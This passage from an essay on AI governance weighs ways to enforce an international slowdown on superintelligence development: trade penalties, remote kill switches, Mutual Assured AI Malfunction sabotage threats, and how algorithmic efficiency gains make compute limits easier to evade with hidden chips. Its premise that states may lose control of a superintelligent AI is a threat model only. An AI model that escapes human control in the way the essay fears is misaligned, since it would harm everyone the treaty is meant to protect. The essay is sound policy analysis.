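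Trade penalties would do much less to stop the United States or China, which makes some of its own AI chips. An embargo also works slowly, because AI chips last for a few years. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 10,000 hidden H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months, so a country that already had the chips could finish before it needed more.

Shared benefits may be a better source of pressure, at least if members deliver them gradually. Plan A would offer other countries access to advanced models, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth from AI. Members could cut off a cheating country's access to models located abroad within hours, but they couldn't take back chips or money already handed over. The threat of losing these benefits would not deter a government that expected superintelligence to provide them all anyway.

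Plan A also has a mechanism aimed at the two leading countries, the United States and China. They would keep building data centres during a slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, they could have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when it began, and the race would resume much faster. Kokotajlo therefore wants new data centres to be easy to destroy. Each country could hold a switch that permanently disabled the other's new chips. Or they could build in third countries, with American centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each government could destroy the other's centres without attacking its homeland.

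This would make leaving the agreement much less rewarding, but each economy would then depend on machines that its rival, or a hacker who gained control of the switch, could turn off. During a dispute over Taiwan, a state might be very tempted to threaten to use the switch, even if nobody had cheated on AI. Scher and colleagues list switches and foreign sites only as possible additions to their draft.

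### Threatening to sabotage the project

Some people think states can deter an AI race without signing an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to bombing a data centre. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, they argue that states have reason to stop a rival's project because it threatens them whether the rival loses control of the AI or succeeds and keeps control. They believe the leading states are already close to this situation.

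The approach they describe has an advantage over a treaty because it doesn't require trust or even talks. It would also punish a government that thinks it can build superintelligence safely, and reassurance cannot restrain such a government. Governments have done similar things before. Stuxnet, a computer program reportedly made by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

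But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In the example above, a government that holds back while its rival builds expects −1.40 if it puts the risk of losing control at 5%. Suppose a strike has a 70% chance of stopping the project, and that war would be as bad as an AI catastrophe. The government should then strike only if it thinks the chance of war is below about 11%. If it puts the risk of losing control at 20%, that threshold rises to about 22%. Governments that are more afraid of losing control therefore make more convincing threats, but they are also more likely to start a war.

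Sabotage may also fail. Critics from several research organisations, whose objections Longterm Wiki summarises, doubt that a state could see a rival's progress clearly enough or that anyone could agree on what should trigger an attack. Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress comes through weekly improvements, none of which is an obvious trigger. An attack on a data centre would leave the algorithms and the researchers' knowledge intact, and a government that expected an attack could copy the model somewhere safer. Rendall and colleagues warn of a different danger. If a state didn't know that secret cyberattacks had compromised its forces, it might enter a confrontation and fight a war that it would otherwise have avoided.

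Defenders of the idea reply that sabotage is already possible, so it is better to plan for it, and that it could support a treaty. The second use seems more promising. Inspectors could tell both governments when a project had crossed an agreed line, so neither would have to guess at the other's intentions, and both would know in advance what crossing it could lead to. The draft treaty tries to do this by asking members not to treat a justified strike as an act of aggression. It is hard to imagine either superpower keeping that promise after an attack on its data centres. The council is supposed to review each strike afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the attacker could presumably veto a finding against itself.

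### When better algorithms need fewer chips

Almost everything described so far depends on dangerous AI needing many chips, but better algorithms steadily reduce that need. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year.

The table shows what would happen to a limit of 10²⁵ operations if efficiency kept tripling every year and chips didn't improve.

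| Years after signing | Operations needed to match the best model allowed at the start | H100s needed to perform them in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 1,170 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 390 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 130 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 14 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²² | 2 |

After four years, a cheater could do the job with fewer than the 16 chips the draft treaty lets anyone keep unsupervised. By then, a company that obeyed the rule and trained with exactly 10²⁵ operations would get a model that would have taken 81 times as many operations to train four years earlier.

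The council could lower the limit every year to compensate. That would work for a while, but inspectors would soon have to look for clusters too small to find, and eventually for home computers. Scher and colleagues say it might be impossible to monitor those and would be wrong to try.

Their main answer is to restrict the research itself. If the restrictions slowed progress from a factor of 3 a year to 1.5, the number of chips in the example would take more than ten years to fall to 16, instead of four. Inspectors would also test the models that members trained legally, and could recommend a lower limit if small models were becoming more capable than expected. But progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, and there would be no warning if a few people secretly made a similar advance.

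The table may exaggerate. Much of the past progress came while companies were spending more on computing every year, and researchers ran expensive tests of many of their ideas. A treaty that stopped the largest experiments would probably slow the discovery of better algorithms even if it banned no research. Replacing a data centre with thousands of scattered machines would also be hard. The largest successful training run of that kind was only about 0.1% of the scale of the leading models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

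Plan A accepts that its limits will weaken over time. It proposes some easy steps to slow the improvement of algorithms, but warns that stopping it might take authoritarian measures, so it aims to finish the work on controlling superintelligence within a decade or two. This is more realistic than expecting inspectors to suppress new ideas for fifty years. But the plan fails if that work takes longer than planned, whereas a ban on research might provide the extra time if governments could enforce it.

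Waiting to sign a treaty would use up some of the same time. If efficiency triples every year, the project that takes 1,170 hidden chips today would take 43 in three years, and Scher and colleagues are not confident that anyone could find so few.
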